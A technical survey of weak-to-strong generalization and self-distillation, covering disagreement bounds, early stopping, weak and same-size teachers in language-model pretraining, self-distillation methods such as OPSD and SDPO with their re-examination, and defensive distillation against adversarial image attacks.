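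"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes two weaknesses in its analogy between small models supervising GPT-4 and humans supervising future models. Future models may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had no particular practice at imitating small models. GPT-4 had also read human answers to similar questions during pretraining, which may have made the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. An experiment with images avoids this second problem. AlexNet, with 56.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, labelled images for two students whose features came from pretraining without labels. The students reached 60.7 and 64.2 per cent, compared with 63.7 and 74.9 per cent when they trained on true labels.

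### The disagreement bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Their theorem covers the prediction of numbers with squared loss. Let g be the true function, t the teacher's and s the student's, and let E stand for the average over new inputs. The student picks the s from its class of functions that makes E(s − t)² as small as possible. If the class contains g and is convex, meaning that it also contains every weighted average of its members, then

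E(s − g)² ≤ E(t − g)² − E(s − t)²

The simplest convex class is a linear one, such as a pretrained network in which only the last layer can change. If functions are treated as points, with the root-mean-square difference between them as distance, the student's class is a flat surface. Suppose the true function lies on this surface, and the teacher is off by 3 along the surface and by 4 at right angles to it. The teacher's squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. The student that best matches the teacher is the nearest point on the surface, which has the error of 3 but not the error of 4. The squared disagreement between student and teacher is 16, and the student's squared error is 25 − 16 = 9.

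If we enlarge the student's class to include the direction at right angles, the nearest point is the teacher itself, so the disagreement is 0 and the student's error is 25, the same as the teacher's. In this theorem, strength helps only if the student's features can express the truth but not the teacher's mistakes.

For a convex class that is not flat, start by expanding the teacher's error:

E(t − g)² = E(t − s)² + E(s − g)² + 2E[(t − s)(s − g)]

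The bound follows if the last term is not negative. Move the student a small fraction h of the way towards the truth, which convexity allows. Its squared disagreement with the teacher changes by

2hE[(t − s)(s − g)] + h²E(s − g)²

The student was already as close to the teacher as its class allows, so this change cannot be negative. A negative first term would outweigh the second for a small enough h and make the change negative, so the first term cannot be negative either.

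Both conditions are necessary. Suppose the truth is 0, the teacher predicts 6, and the class contains only the constants 0 and 10, so it is not convex. The student picks 10, the closer of the two to 6, and its squared error is 100 against the teacher's 36. The second condition fails if the 4 at right angles to the surface is part of the truth. If the teacher has learned that part correctly, its squared error is only 9, while the student, which cannot express it, has 25. Charikar and colleagues allow for small violations of the second condition. If the best function in the class has a squared error of ε, the bound weakens by a term of order √ε, and a limited number of examples weakens it further.

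In their simulations, the gain was almost exactly equal to the disagreement. They also predicted properties of molecules, with a 12-layer transformer as the student and much smaller transformers as teachers. On one dataset, which measures how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the student's predicted error (the teacher's error minus the disagreement) ranged from 0.90 to 1.20 across eight teachers. The students' actual errors were 0.04 to 0.17 higher, so the bound did not hold exactly, but the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error.

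A student's disagreement with its teacher is not evidence of improvement when the theorem's conditions fail. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles in their simulations, so that the network with better features taught the one with worse features, the student did worse than its teacher by an amount that matched their disagreement. With little pretraining data, a two-layer network learned better features than an eight-layer one, and the eight-layer network lost accuracy as its student. Depth therefore doesn't reliably indicate which model is stronger in the theorem's sense.

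Burns and colleagues had already tested the effect of errors that a student can copy, using linear classifiers on fixed features from one language model. The teacher used some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher exactly. It barely improved on the teacher. They then replaced the teacher's labels with true labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the teacher's accuracy. This time the student was much more accurate than its labels, because no combination of features could predict which labels were wrong.

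### From squared loss to cross-entropy

Classifiers normally train with cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the bound to Bregman divergences, a family of measures of difference that includes both squared distance and the KL divergence. For classification it becomes

E KL(g ‖ s) ≤ E KL(g ‖ t) − E KL(s ‖ t)

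where g, t and s are now distributions over the classes. Take a single input with two possible answers, and suppose the true probability of the first is 0.9, the teacher says 0.3, and the student can only express probabilities from 0.6 upwards. The student settles on 0.6, the closest it can get. The teacher's divergence from the truth is 0.79 and the disagreement is 0.19, so the bound guarantees the student at most 0.60. Its actual divergence is 0.23.

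The theorem fits ordinary training less well than this example suggests. Its student minimises KL(s ‖ t), whereas the standard distillation loss uses KL(t ‖ s). Softmax classifiers also do not form a convex class, because a single classifier of the same kind usually cannot produce the average of two classifiers' probabilities. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student be a weighted average of k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

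*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes both conditions by averaging over training runs as well as inputs. The gain is then at least the expected disagreement minus a remainder, which is zero when the student's prediction matches the average of all the teachers that could have led to that student. Suppose the true value is 10 and randomness in training makes the teacher predict 8 or 12 with equal probability. A student that predicts 10 in both cases has no error, while its teacher has a squared error of 4, so the gain is 4, which equals their squared disagreement. A student that copies whichever teacher it gets also has a remainder of zero, but it has no disagreement and no gain. If every possible teacher predicts 12, a student with a remainder of zero also predicts 12. The student can therefore remove errors that vary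 between teachers, but not errors that all of them share.

Xu and colleagues prove that in one form of ridge regression, a large enough student reaches this average while still disagreeing with its actual teacher. They also cover the standard order of the KL divergence, but there they measure error as KL(s ‖ g), which is infinite if the truth is one-hot and the student assigns any probability to another class.

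For cross-entropy, their analysis suggests that weak-to-strong training works better when the student's predictions have low entropy, which fits the success of Burns and colleagues' confidence term. In the smoothing account, by contrast, a weak teacher helps by limiting the student's confidence. Both can be right, because a student that learns only from an uncertain teacher may well be underconfident, while training on one-hot labels tends to make a student overconfident.

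### Stopping before the student learns the errors

A student that could copy its teacher completely may still do better if training stops before it does. Burns and colleagues saw this in models trained to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy rose and then fell, well before it had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment, which they found using the true labels, typically raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language tasks. This is cheating in their setting, because a real supervisor would have no true labels, but it would be legitimate for a model trained with both true labels and a weak teacher.

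In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) calculated how much early stopping can achieve. They used a setting that Marko Medvedev and colleagues studied in 2025, in which teacher and student are two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. The teacher has a limited number of units and is trained perfectly on unlimited data, so all of its error comes from its limited width. The student is infinitely wide and is trained only on the teacher's outputs. It learns different parts of those outputs at different speeds, as gradient descent does in linear regression.

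Scale the true function so that its mean square is 1, and suppose that it consists of components that the student learns at the same speed. In Oliveira and Paquette's formulas, a teacher error of L then splits into two parts:

L = L² + L(1 − L)

The first part of the teacher's error arises because the average of teachers over all random first layers reproduces only a share 1 − L of the true function. The second part comes from how individual teachers vary around that average, mostly in components that the student learns slowly. With L = 0.01, the two parts are 0.0001 and 0.0099. If training stops after the student has learned the true function but before it has learned the slow components, its error can be close to the first part alone. Oliveira and Paquette prove that no stopping time can bring the student's error below L², and that a well-chosen one brings it to the same order of magnitude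 as L². If training never stops, the student reproduces the teacher and its error returns to L.

The best stopping time depends on the true function. In one of their examples, the true function mixes a large, simple component with a very small, complicated one, and the teacher is wide enough to learn both. With D input dimensions, the teacher's error shrinks like 1/D³ and the best student's like 1/D⁵. A quadratic improvement would give 1/D⁶, but by the time the student has learned the complicated component, it has also copied some of the teacher's errors. If the teacher is too narrow to learn the complicated component, no stopping time improves the error by more than a constant factor. The student in this model can remove the teacher's random variation, but it cannot learn anything the teacher could not represent.

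These results rest on an approximation that treats the random features as Gaussian. The approximation matches the simulations closely, but Oliveira and Paquette have not proved that it holds for the networks they study.

### Stronger regularisation and too few examples

An explicit penalty can replace early stopping. Behrad Moniri and Hamed Hassani showed in 2025 that a student can make up for a teacher with too little regularisation, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026). As in the ridge results, a larger penalty for the teacher might have had much the same effect.

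A single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example, also regularises. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this case for linear regression in *What Makes a Strong Model?*. They divide the student's error into the error from what its features cannot express, the noise it inherits from the teacher, and the error from its own training. A strong student filters out much of the noise that the teacher's training left in the weaker directions.

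Zeinalpour and Najafi asked whether the student needs any such advantage. Their teacher and student are linear models with the same p features and no penalty, and both train until they fit their data perfectly. When many solutions fit, each model takes the one with the smallest weights. The student trains on m new inputs that the teacher has labelled. If m is at least p, the inputs determine all the weights, and the student copies the teacher exactly. If m is smaller, the student learns only the part of the teacher's weights that its inputs determine.

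A small example shows why a student can benefit from seeing only some of the teacher's answers. Suppose the inputs (2, 1) and (2, −1) are equally common and the true answer is the first feature. The teacher wrongly adds twice the second feature, so its mean squared error is 4. A student that sees both inputs copies the teacher and has the same error. If a student sees only (2, 1), the teacher's answer is 4, the smallest weights that fit are 1.6 and 0.8, and the student's error over both inputs is 2.08. If it sees only (2, −1), the teacher's answer is 0, the smallest weights that fit are both zero, and the error is 4. The average error of students that see one input is therefore 3.04, which is lower than the teacher's.

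But if the teacher adds only half the second feature, its error is 0.25 and the average student's is 0.49. With too few examples, the student misses some of the truth along with the teacher's mistakes, so the shortage helps only when the mistakes are large enough.

The gain also depends on how strongly the features vary in different directions. If they vary equally in all directions, the student loses equal shares of the truth and the teacher's error, and Zeinalpour and Najafi show that it cannot improve on the teacher. They then assume that the variance in the i-th strongest direction is i⁻ᵃ, that the labels are noisy, and that the teacher had fewer examples than features. When the number of features is large and a is between 1 and 2, the student improves on the teacher for any m that is a fixed fraction of p. When a is between 2 and about 2.4, m must also exceed a certain fraction of p.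 If there is little noise, a student with a single example does worse than its teacher.

In their second model, the student has more random features than the teacher. Either the number of examples or the number of features can then prevent exact copying, and the scarcer of the two determines how much of the teacher's error the student copies. If examples are scarcer, the student improves only when their number is within a certain range. If features are scarcer, the student needs more than a certain number of them to improve, and additional examples help. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that Busbridge and colleagues found a similar upper limit in language models in 2025, where too many teacher-labelled examples removed the student's advantage.

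### Learning features the teacher cannot use

In most of these models, the student can discard part of what the teacher learned but cannot learn anything new. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a student that learns new features. Their artificial images contain easy features, hard ones or both, as a picture of a dog might show its face, its tail or both. A linear teacher can use only the easy features, so on images that contain only hard ones it is right half the time, no better than guessing.

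The student is a two-layer network that can use both easy and hard features. When an image contains both, the teacher usually labels it correctly using the easy feature, and the student can learn the hard feature from the same image. On images with only hard features, the teacher's guesses are right half the time, so they do not push the student consistently in a wrong direction. This requires images with both features to be much more common than images with only hard ones. The setting resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view data, except that the teacher cannot use the hard features.

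The effect of long training depends on the amount of data. With relatively little, the student fits every weak label, including the wrong ones, by memorising irrelevant details of the images. It still classifies new images almost perfectly unless the dataset is below a certain size, in which case the memorised errors spoil its predictions. With plenty of data, the student's test error falls to near zero early in training, while the student still disagrees with many of the wrong labels. When Oh and colleagues continued training until the loss on the weak labels was zero, the test error rose to about the teacher's level.

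### From beating the teacher to beating the labels

These results mostly compare the student with its teacher, as in claim (a). Wu and colleagues, for instance, define success with a weak teacher as the student having a lower error than the teacher. They compare learning from a teacher with learning from true labels mainly when the teacher is strong.

In the setting of the disagreement bound, claim (b) is false. The student's class contains the truth, so with enough true labels its squared error is 0 instead of 9. If the student trains on a blend of the true labels and the teacher's predictions, with weight α on the teacher, it ends up 3α away from the truth. Its squared error is then 9α², which is 2.25 at α = 0.5, so any weight on the teacher increases the error. A weak teacher can help only if the student would make errors when trained on the labels alone, because there are too few labels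 or some are wrong.

How much it helps then depends on how similar the errors are. Let e_y be the student's error after training on the labels alone, and e_t its error after training on the teacher's outputs alone, with the same inputs. In ridge regression, predictions are a linear function of the targets, so blending the targets blends the errors, and the squared error becomes

(1 − α)²E(e_y²) + α²E(e_t²) + 2α(1 − α)E(e_y e_t)

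A small weight on the teacher lowers the student's expected squared error if E(e_y e_t) is less than E(e_y²). Suppose the squared error is 4 with the labels alone and 9 with the teacher alone. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the best weight α on the teacher is 4/13, or about 0.31, and the squared error falls from 4 to about 2.8. If their correlation is above two thirds, every positive α makes the student worse. A teacher can therefore be much weaker than its student and still satisfy claim (b), if it leads the student into different mistakes from those the labels cause. This condition is only a guide for deep networks, because they do not respond linearly to their targets. It fits Lee and Lee's finding that the weakest auxiliary classifier, which shared the fewest layers with the final one, improved the teacher most.

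Components of one model also share their training data, whereas in Burns and colleagues' language experiments, and in the models of Zeinalpour and Najafi, Wu and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues, the teacher labels inputs it did not train on. This difference matters because a teacher's outputs on its own training data can be little more than a copy of the labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi's teacher, which has no penalty, would reproduce those labels exactly, and deep networks that classify nearly all their training images correctly come close to this. Random crops, dropout and using early teachers reduce the problem.

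The deeper layers build on the features that a shallow classifier uses, so the deep classifier may be able to reproduce the shallow one's mistakes, much like the linear students that barely improved on teachers using some of the students' features. The theorems also assume a finished teacher, and most fix the student's features in advance. When components train together, the teacher keeps changing and the losses reshape the features of both. Sun and colleagues' direction test measured the gains from shallow-to-deep teaching against label-only baselines, as claim (b) requires, but none of these theorems covers such joint training.

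On some of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues trained the whole student on weak labels and then refitted only its last layer to true ones, which gave an average accuracy of 78 per cent. Refitting the last layer of the original pretrained model to true labels gave 72 per cent, so the weak labels had improved the student's features. But training the whole model on true labels gave 82 per cent. They do not report training all the layers on both kinds of label at once, which would have tested claim (b) directly.

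## Weak and same-size teachers for language models

Lu and Liu tested claim (b) directly in May 2026. During pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, they trained students on a teacher's predictions as well as the true labels. They then compared each student with the same model trained without a teacher. Burns and colleagues had trained their students on weak labels alone. Lu and Liu's teachers were separate models, so the results apply only indirectly to components of one model.

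### Twenty-four teachers

The teachers came in four sizes, from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, and each size trained on six amounts of text, from 10 to 300 billion tokens. The student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. The temperature was 1, and the mixing weight α took six values from 0.2 to 1.

Lu and Liu measured perplexity on unseen pages from the training source ("in-domain"), perplexity on eleven other collections of text, and accuracy on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows some of the results as percentage changes from training without a teacher, at the best mixing weight for each measure. Positive numbers are improvements. The benchmark changes are relative, so a gain of 1.5 per cent on an average score of 40 is 0.6 points.

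| Teacher's parameters (billions) | Teacher's tokens (billions) | In-domain perplexity (%) | Perplexity on other text (%) | Benchmark accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −0.5 |
| 1.7 | 10 | −1.4 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.7 | 30 | −1.2 | −0.5 | +1.3 |
| 0.7 | 50 | −0.3 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| 1.7 | 50 | +1.0 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| 8.0 | 50 | +3.9 | +7.3 | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 300 | +0.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
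| 1.7 | 300 | +3.3 | +7.6 | +4.3 |
| 8.0 | 300 | +4.0 | +7.2 | +2.8 |

The small teacher trained on 50 billion tokens is less than half the student's size, saw no more text, and has a higher perplexity than the plain student on the training source and on all eleven other collections. Its student still improved on nine of those eleven, but got slightly worse on the training source. A teacher with the same size and amount of training text as the student, but a different random seed, improved all three measures. The two weakest teachers in the table made all three worse.

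The small teacher trained on 300 billion tokens is slightly weaker than the plain student in-domain, with a perplexity of 12.5 compared with 12.2, but it is much stronger on a multilingual collection of questions and answers, where it scores 8.4 and the student 12.1. The student's largest gain from this teacher, 16 per cent, was on that collection, so a teacher that is weaker on average can still be stronger than its student on the text where it helps.

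Weak teachers need a low mixing weight, α. For the small teacher with 50 billion tokens, the best α was 0.2 on all three measures, while for the largest teacher with the same amount of text it was 0.8. When the student trained on the small teacher's outputs alone, its perplexity rose by 22 per cent in-domain and by 28 per cent on other text. Even with the same-size teacher, training without the true labels raised both perplexities by about 6 per cent, although born-again image networks did best without true labels.

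Lu and Liu also varied the student's size, training every model on 50 billion tokens. The student with 8 billion parameters got worse in-domain with all three smaller teachers, by 3.2, 1.9 and 0.6 per cent as the teacher's size rose from 0.7 to 3.8 billion parameters. On other text it improved by 1.4, 3.4 and 4.8 per cent. The best mixing weight for the three in-domain results was 0.2, the lowest they tried, so a lower weight might have reduced the harm.

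Stronger teachers helped more, but only up to a point. With the largest teacher, the gain in benchmark accuracy peaked at 4.3 per cent when the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens and fell to 2.8 per cent at 300 billion. Lu and Liu conclude that how well a teacher suits its student matters more than how strong it is.

### How much could be chance

Choosing the best of six mixing weights separately for each measure inflates the measured gains from distillation. To check this, Lu and Liu chose a single weight for each teacher, using the best average over all the evaluations. The figures for the small teacher trained on 50 billion tokens stayed the same, and the equal teacher's gain on other text fell only from 3.5 to 3.0 per cent. But with the small teacher trained on 300 billion tokens, the in-domain change went from +0.9 to −0.3 per cent. Lu and Liu still chose the single weight on the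 same tests that measured the gains.

A larger experiment used only α = 0.2 and trained the teachers, the student and the baseline on 300 billion tokens each. The small teacher worsened in-domain perplexity by 0.8 per cent, but improved perplexity on other text by 2.4 and benchmark accuracy by 0.3. The equal teacher improved all three, by 0.2, 2.8 and 1.0 respectively. The benefit on other text therefore does not depend on picking the best weight afterwards.

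Lu and Liu report only one run per setting. The equal teacher gives a rough idea of the noise, because it is the same kind of model as the baseline, trained with a different seed. The two differ by 0.3 per cent in-domain. On the other collections they differ by less than 0.2 per cent on average, but by over 5 per cent on one collection of program code. The small teacher's in-domain change of −0.3 per cent could therefore be chance, but its gain of 1.6 per cent on other text probably isn't, especially since the gain rises steadily with the teacher's training, from −3.2 per cent at 10 billion tokens to +4.4 per cent at 300 billion. However, all 24 teachers are compared with the same baseline, so a baseline that happened to train poorly would inflate every gain.

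The benchmark results are much less reliable. Two models with 3.8 billion parameters that differed only in their seeds scored 42.9 and 42.2 per cent. That is a relative difference of 1.7 per cent, more than either the small or the equal-sized teacher added. The small teacher's average gain of 0.7 per cent would also become a slight loss without one set of four-option medical exam questions. The plain student scored 24.5 per cent on these, about the same as guessing, and the distilled student scored 27.7. Noise on this scale could also explain the largest teacher's apparent decline after 30 billion tokens.

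### Regularisation without repeated examples

A student in these experiments never sees the same text twice, so its training loss on each new batch is close to its test loss. A teacher has little or no gap between them to reduce, so less overfitting in the usual sense cannot explain the gains. Three other explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

One possible reason a weak or same-size teacher helps is that it has read different text from its student. The two drew their text from the same pool with different seeds. The longest runs used 300 billion tokens without repetition, so the pool must be at least that large, and two random draws of 50 billion tokens would share at most about a sixth of their text on average. Even an equal teacher can therefore pass on what it learned from text its student never saw. Components that train together on the same batches lack this advantage.

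Training a model on more text without a teacher improves it even more. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens has an in-domain perplexity of 11.2. Training a teacher of the same size on 50 billion tokens and then its student on another 50 billion takes at least as much computation, but the student only reaches 12.05. Weak teachers are therefore most attractive when they already exist, such as a developer's previous generation of models.

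Soft targets are also less noisy than the single next token in a text. According to Xie, Schmidt and Duchi's analysis of training paths, this should speed up learning. Lu and Liu's training curves are consistent with this, as a higher mixing weight initially reduced the loss faster with every teacher, including those that led to a worse final result.

The third possibility is closer to regularisation. With a weak teacher, the student lost a little accuracy on the training source and gained on other text, as it would if the teacher kept it from specialising too much in educational web pages. Perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes, which may be more common on unfamiliar text, and most of the students that improved were less confident than the baseline. Lu and Liu do not report the baseline's results at a slightly higher test-time temperature, which would show how much of the gain comes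 from lower confidence alone.

Lu and Liu reject regularisation as the explanation for distillation's gains, because distillation helped most on tokens that are hard to predict. Perplexity improved by at most about 1 per cent on easy tokens and by 4 to 12 per cent on the hardest. They argue that a regulariser would help all tokens about equally. But regularisation can have uneven effects, as both ridge regression and their own formula for label smoothing show.

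They also checked whether the true token was among each model's ten most likely. Where it was in the teacher's top ten but not the baseline's, the student's perplexity improved by 30 to 40 per cent, and where it was only in the baseline's, perplexity worsened by 55 to 65 per cent. Some of this would happen without any teaching, because the baseline did badly on the first group of tokens and well on the second by definition. A newly trained model would therefore tend to do better on the first group and worse on the second.

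### Teachers that have seen the answer

After pretraining, developers train language models further on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Several methods from 2026 use the model as its own teacher at this stage, with extra material in the teacher's input. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) calls this input the "privileged view" and notes that it makes the teacher better informed without adding parameters. The teacher is meant to be stronger than the student, so gains from these methods are not evidence that weak teachers help.

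*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The student receives a mathematics problem and writes an answer. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the same problem and a correct solution. The teacher only computes next-token probabilities at each position of the student's answer, and the student trains to match them. If the student has just written "6 × 2 + 2 =", a teacher given the solution should assign nearly all the probability to "14". Because the student trains on its own answers, it gets corrections for the kinds of mistake it makes.

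The table compares OPSD with GRPO by average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a problem and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

| Model's parameters (billions) | Before (%) | GRPO, best checkpoint (%) | OPSD, after 100 steps (%) | OPSD, best checkpoint (%) |
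|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4 | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

Only the smallest model gained much. The "best checkpoint" scores are also the highest reached on the test problems themselves, and at a fixed 100 steps the middle model gained just 0.2 points. OPSD's advantage in efficiency is clearer, because it needs one answer of about 1,000 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 each.

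The soft targets seem to matter. Zhao and colleagues also tried using the teacher's probability only for the token the student had written, instead of the whole distribution. The share of problems from one competition that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts then fell from 84.1 to 82.1 per cent.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SDPO, in which the extra material is feedback, such as an error message from a failed program or a successful attempt at the same problem. In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". With this feedback in its input, the same model gives a lower probability to the few tokens that caused the error. The training signal for each possible token is log(t/s), where t is the probability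 with the feedback and s is the probability without it. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.02, the signal is about −3.4. If the two probabilities are equal, the signal is zero. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token of an answer the same signal.

Hübotter and colleagues reported 48.8 per cent accuracy on competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO. Average accuracy on science questions and tool use (choosing the right command for another program) was 70.2 per cent, compared with 66.6 per cent for GRPO. Larger models gained more in programming, which suggests that a model must be good at using feedback before it can teach itself this way.

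*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* applies the same idea to teaching a model new skills without losing old ones, so its evaluation covers earlier tasks as well as the new one. Only the teacher sees a demonstration of the task. The method starts from the student's own answers and a teacher with the same weights, so the targets should stay fairly close to what the model already does. But as *iSDFT* (2026) points out, the student still trains to match the teacher completely, which favours learning the new task over keeping the old ones. *iSDFT* instead sets a target between the student's current predictions and the teacher's.

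### Results on new problems

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) re-examined OPSD and SDPO. They found that SDPO's programming results came from the same problems the model had trained on, with only half of each problem's test cases held out of training. They split the problems in half, trained on one half for 200 steps, and repeated each run with four seeds. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

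| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Most of SDPO's gain carried over to unseen test cases for the training problems, which explains the original result. But SDPO did not help any of the models on new problems, and it produced fewer distinct solutions than GRPO. SDPO overfit to the training problems despite its soft targets.

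The results for science and tool use were similar. Adhinarta and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on each of five subjects and tested it on all five. SDPO and GRPO reached similar average accuracy on the subject used for training, at 66.1 and 67.0 per cent. Training on any of the four sciences with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, whereas GRPO raised it slightly. After training on tool use, average accuracy on the other subjects rose slightly with SDPO and fell slightly with GRPO.

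Adhinarta and colleagues tested whether OPSD's gains came from showing the teacher the solution. Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. In the original experiments, only the teacher used reasoning mode, so it had two advantages over the student. To separate them, Adhinarta and colleagues turned off the teacher's reasoning mode, removed the solution or replaced it with the solution to a different problem. These are the average accuracies for the 8-billion-parameter model.

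| Teacher's reasoning mode | Solution shown to the teacher | Student tested with reasoning (%) | Student tested without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| On | Correct | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| On | None | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| On | From another problem | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| Off | Correct | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Off | None | 64.5 | 20.4 |
| Off | From another problem | 64.9 | 19.1 |

The correct solution made no useful difference. The large gains in the last column appear only when the teacher is in reasoning mode, and they come from the student learning to reason at length even when that mode is off. Adhinarta and colleagues report that other groups reached the same conclusion about OPSD in 2026.

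The row with reasoning off and no solution comes closest to a model teaching itself without any advantage, since only the wording of the teacher's prompt differs from the student's. The student gained 1.4 points with reasoning and 1.1 without. Under the same conditions, the smallest Qwen3 model gained 1.5 points with reasoning but lost 2.6 without. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test problems, so gains of about one point may not be real.

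Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's first training step with the direction that would raise scores on new problems. On the Qwen3 models, OPSD's steps pointed slightly away from the helpful direction in all 24 versions tested. They hardly varied between seeds, while GRPO's varied a lot. Soft targets thus gave the low-noise signal predicted by theory, but in an unhelpful direction. The measure is imperfect, however. It used GRPO to estimate the helpful direction, which may favour GRPO, and OPSD with a reasoning teacher greatly improved direct answers even though its first steps pointed away from that estimate.

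The re-examination covers only two methods and two model families. It does not test the continual-learning method, newer versions of self-distillation, or tasks whose answers a program cannot check.

### Layers, loops and heads of one model

Little work from 2026 distils between parts of one language model, and most of it uses the stronger part as the teacher. For example, in *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), during pretraining, the model's main output head teaches extra heads that predict tokens further ahead. The loss treats the main head's output as a constant, because the aim is to improve the extra heads without harming the main one.

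Soft targets are not always better, even when a stronger component teaches a weaker one. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) adds early exits to Mistral 7B, an older open-weight model, and reports that the exits consistently did better when trained on the true tokens than when distilled from the full model's output.

Looped models can give a prediction after every pass through their layers, so they contain several components of different strength. In *LoOPSD* (2026), a model that repeats some of its layers teaches its own standard version, which runs each layer once. The teacher uses more computation than the student but has no extra information. The student improved mainly in its later layers, although the loss applied only to the final output.

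Weaker components have also helped stronger ones without acting as ordinary teachers. In *Weak-Driven Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) save earlier, weaker checkpoints of a model and mix their logits into later training. This is meant to help with difficult examples that ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers leaves under-learned.

Zhang (2026), in *The Teacher Is Already Inside*, uses the weakest component of a looped model to improve the strongest. The model, Ouro, has 1.4 billion parameters and makes four passes. A frozen copy of its last pass could not teach it anything, because the two would agree from the start and the loss would be zero. Zhang therefore builds a teacher that lies beyond the last pass. If p₁ and p₄ are the frozen model's probabilities after the first and last passes, the teacher's probabilities are proportional to

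p₄^(1 + w) / p₁^w

with w = 0.5. Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.4 after the first pass to 0.6 after the last, and there is only one alternative. The teacher then gives it 0.69, continuing the change that the extra passes made. For a student output s, training minimises, apart from a constant,

(1 + w) · KL(s ‖ p₄) − w · KL(s ‖ p₁)

The minus sign moves the student away from the weak component's predictions. A negative mixing weight has a similar effect in ridge regression. The teacher has to stay frozen, because each time it was recomputed from the improved student, the difference between the passes would grow by a factor of 1.5, without limit.

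Zhang's method raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 61.15 to 63.69 per cent. GRPO reached 62.32 per cent and OPSD 61.77, although both use correct answers or solutions, which Zhang's method does not. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences between the methods are uncertain.

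## Resistance to adversarial inputs

Adversarial inputs are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model fail. Self-distillation alone does not protect against them, though it looked like a strong defence for a few months in 2015 and 2016. Soft targets can help make a network robust when it also trains on altered images.

### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network at a high temperature and recorded its outputs on the training images. They then trained a second network of the same design on those outputs, at the same temperature, and ran it at temperature 1. They called this method defensive distillation.

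Many attacks calculate slopes, which measure how much each pixel affects the output, and then change the pixels with the most useful effect. Papernot and colleagues expected soft targets to produce a smoother network with smaller slopes, so that an attacker would have to change more of the image. Distillation reduced the success rate of the attack they tested from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10. With the best settings, the slopes shrank by a factor of 10³⁰.

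In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that defensive distillation appeared robust because the temperature changes between training and use. At a training temperature of 100, the network divides its logits by 100 before applying softmax, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger. In use, the temperature is 1, so the logits are no longer scaled down. In the paper's MNIST networks, the average size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482.

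A case with two classes shows why this stops an attack. The slope of a softmax probability p with respect to the gap between the logits is p(1 − p). If the gap is 5, the slope is about 0.007. If the gap is 500, it is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer normally rounds to zero, so the gradient no longer indicates which pixels to change. But multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change the top answer for any image, so every altered image that fools the original network also fools the scaled one.

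The original attack used the slopes of the logits and failed for a related reason. It gave equal importance to equal changes in any logit, although raising a logit from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the probabilities. Larger logits made this flaw much worse. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 before applying softmax, used the slopes of the resulting probabilities and made two smaller changes to the attack. It then succeeded on 96.4 per cent of images, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86 per cent and changed 45 pixels. Because they had adapted the attack to the distilled network, these results do not prove that distillation made the network more vulnerable, but they show no sign that it gave any protection.

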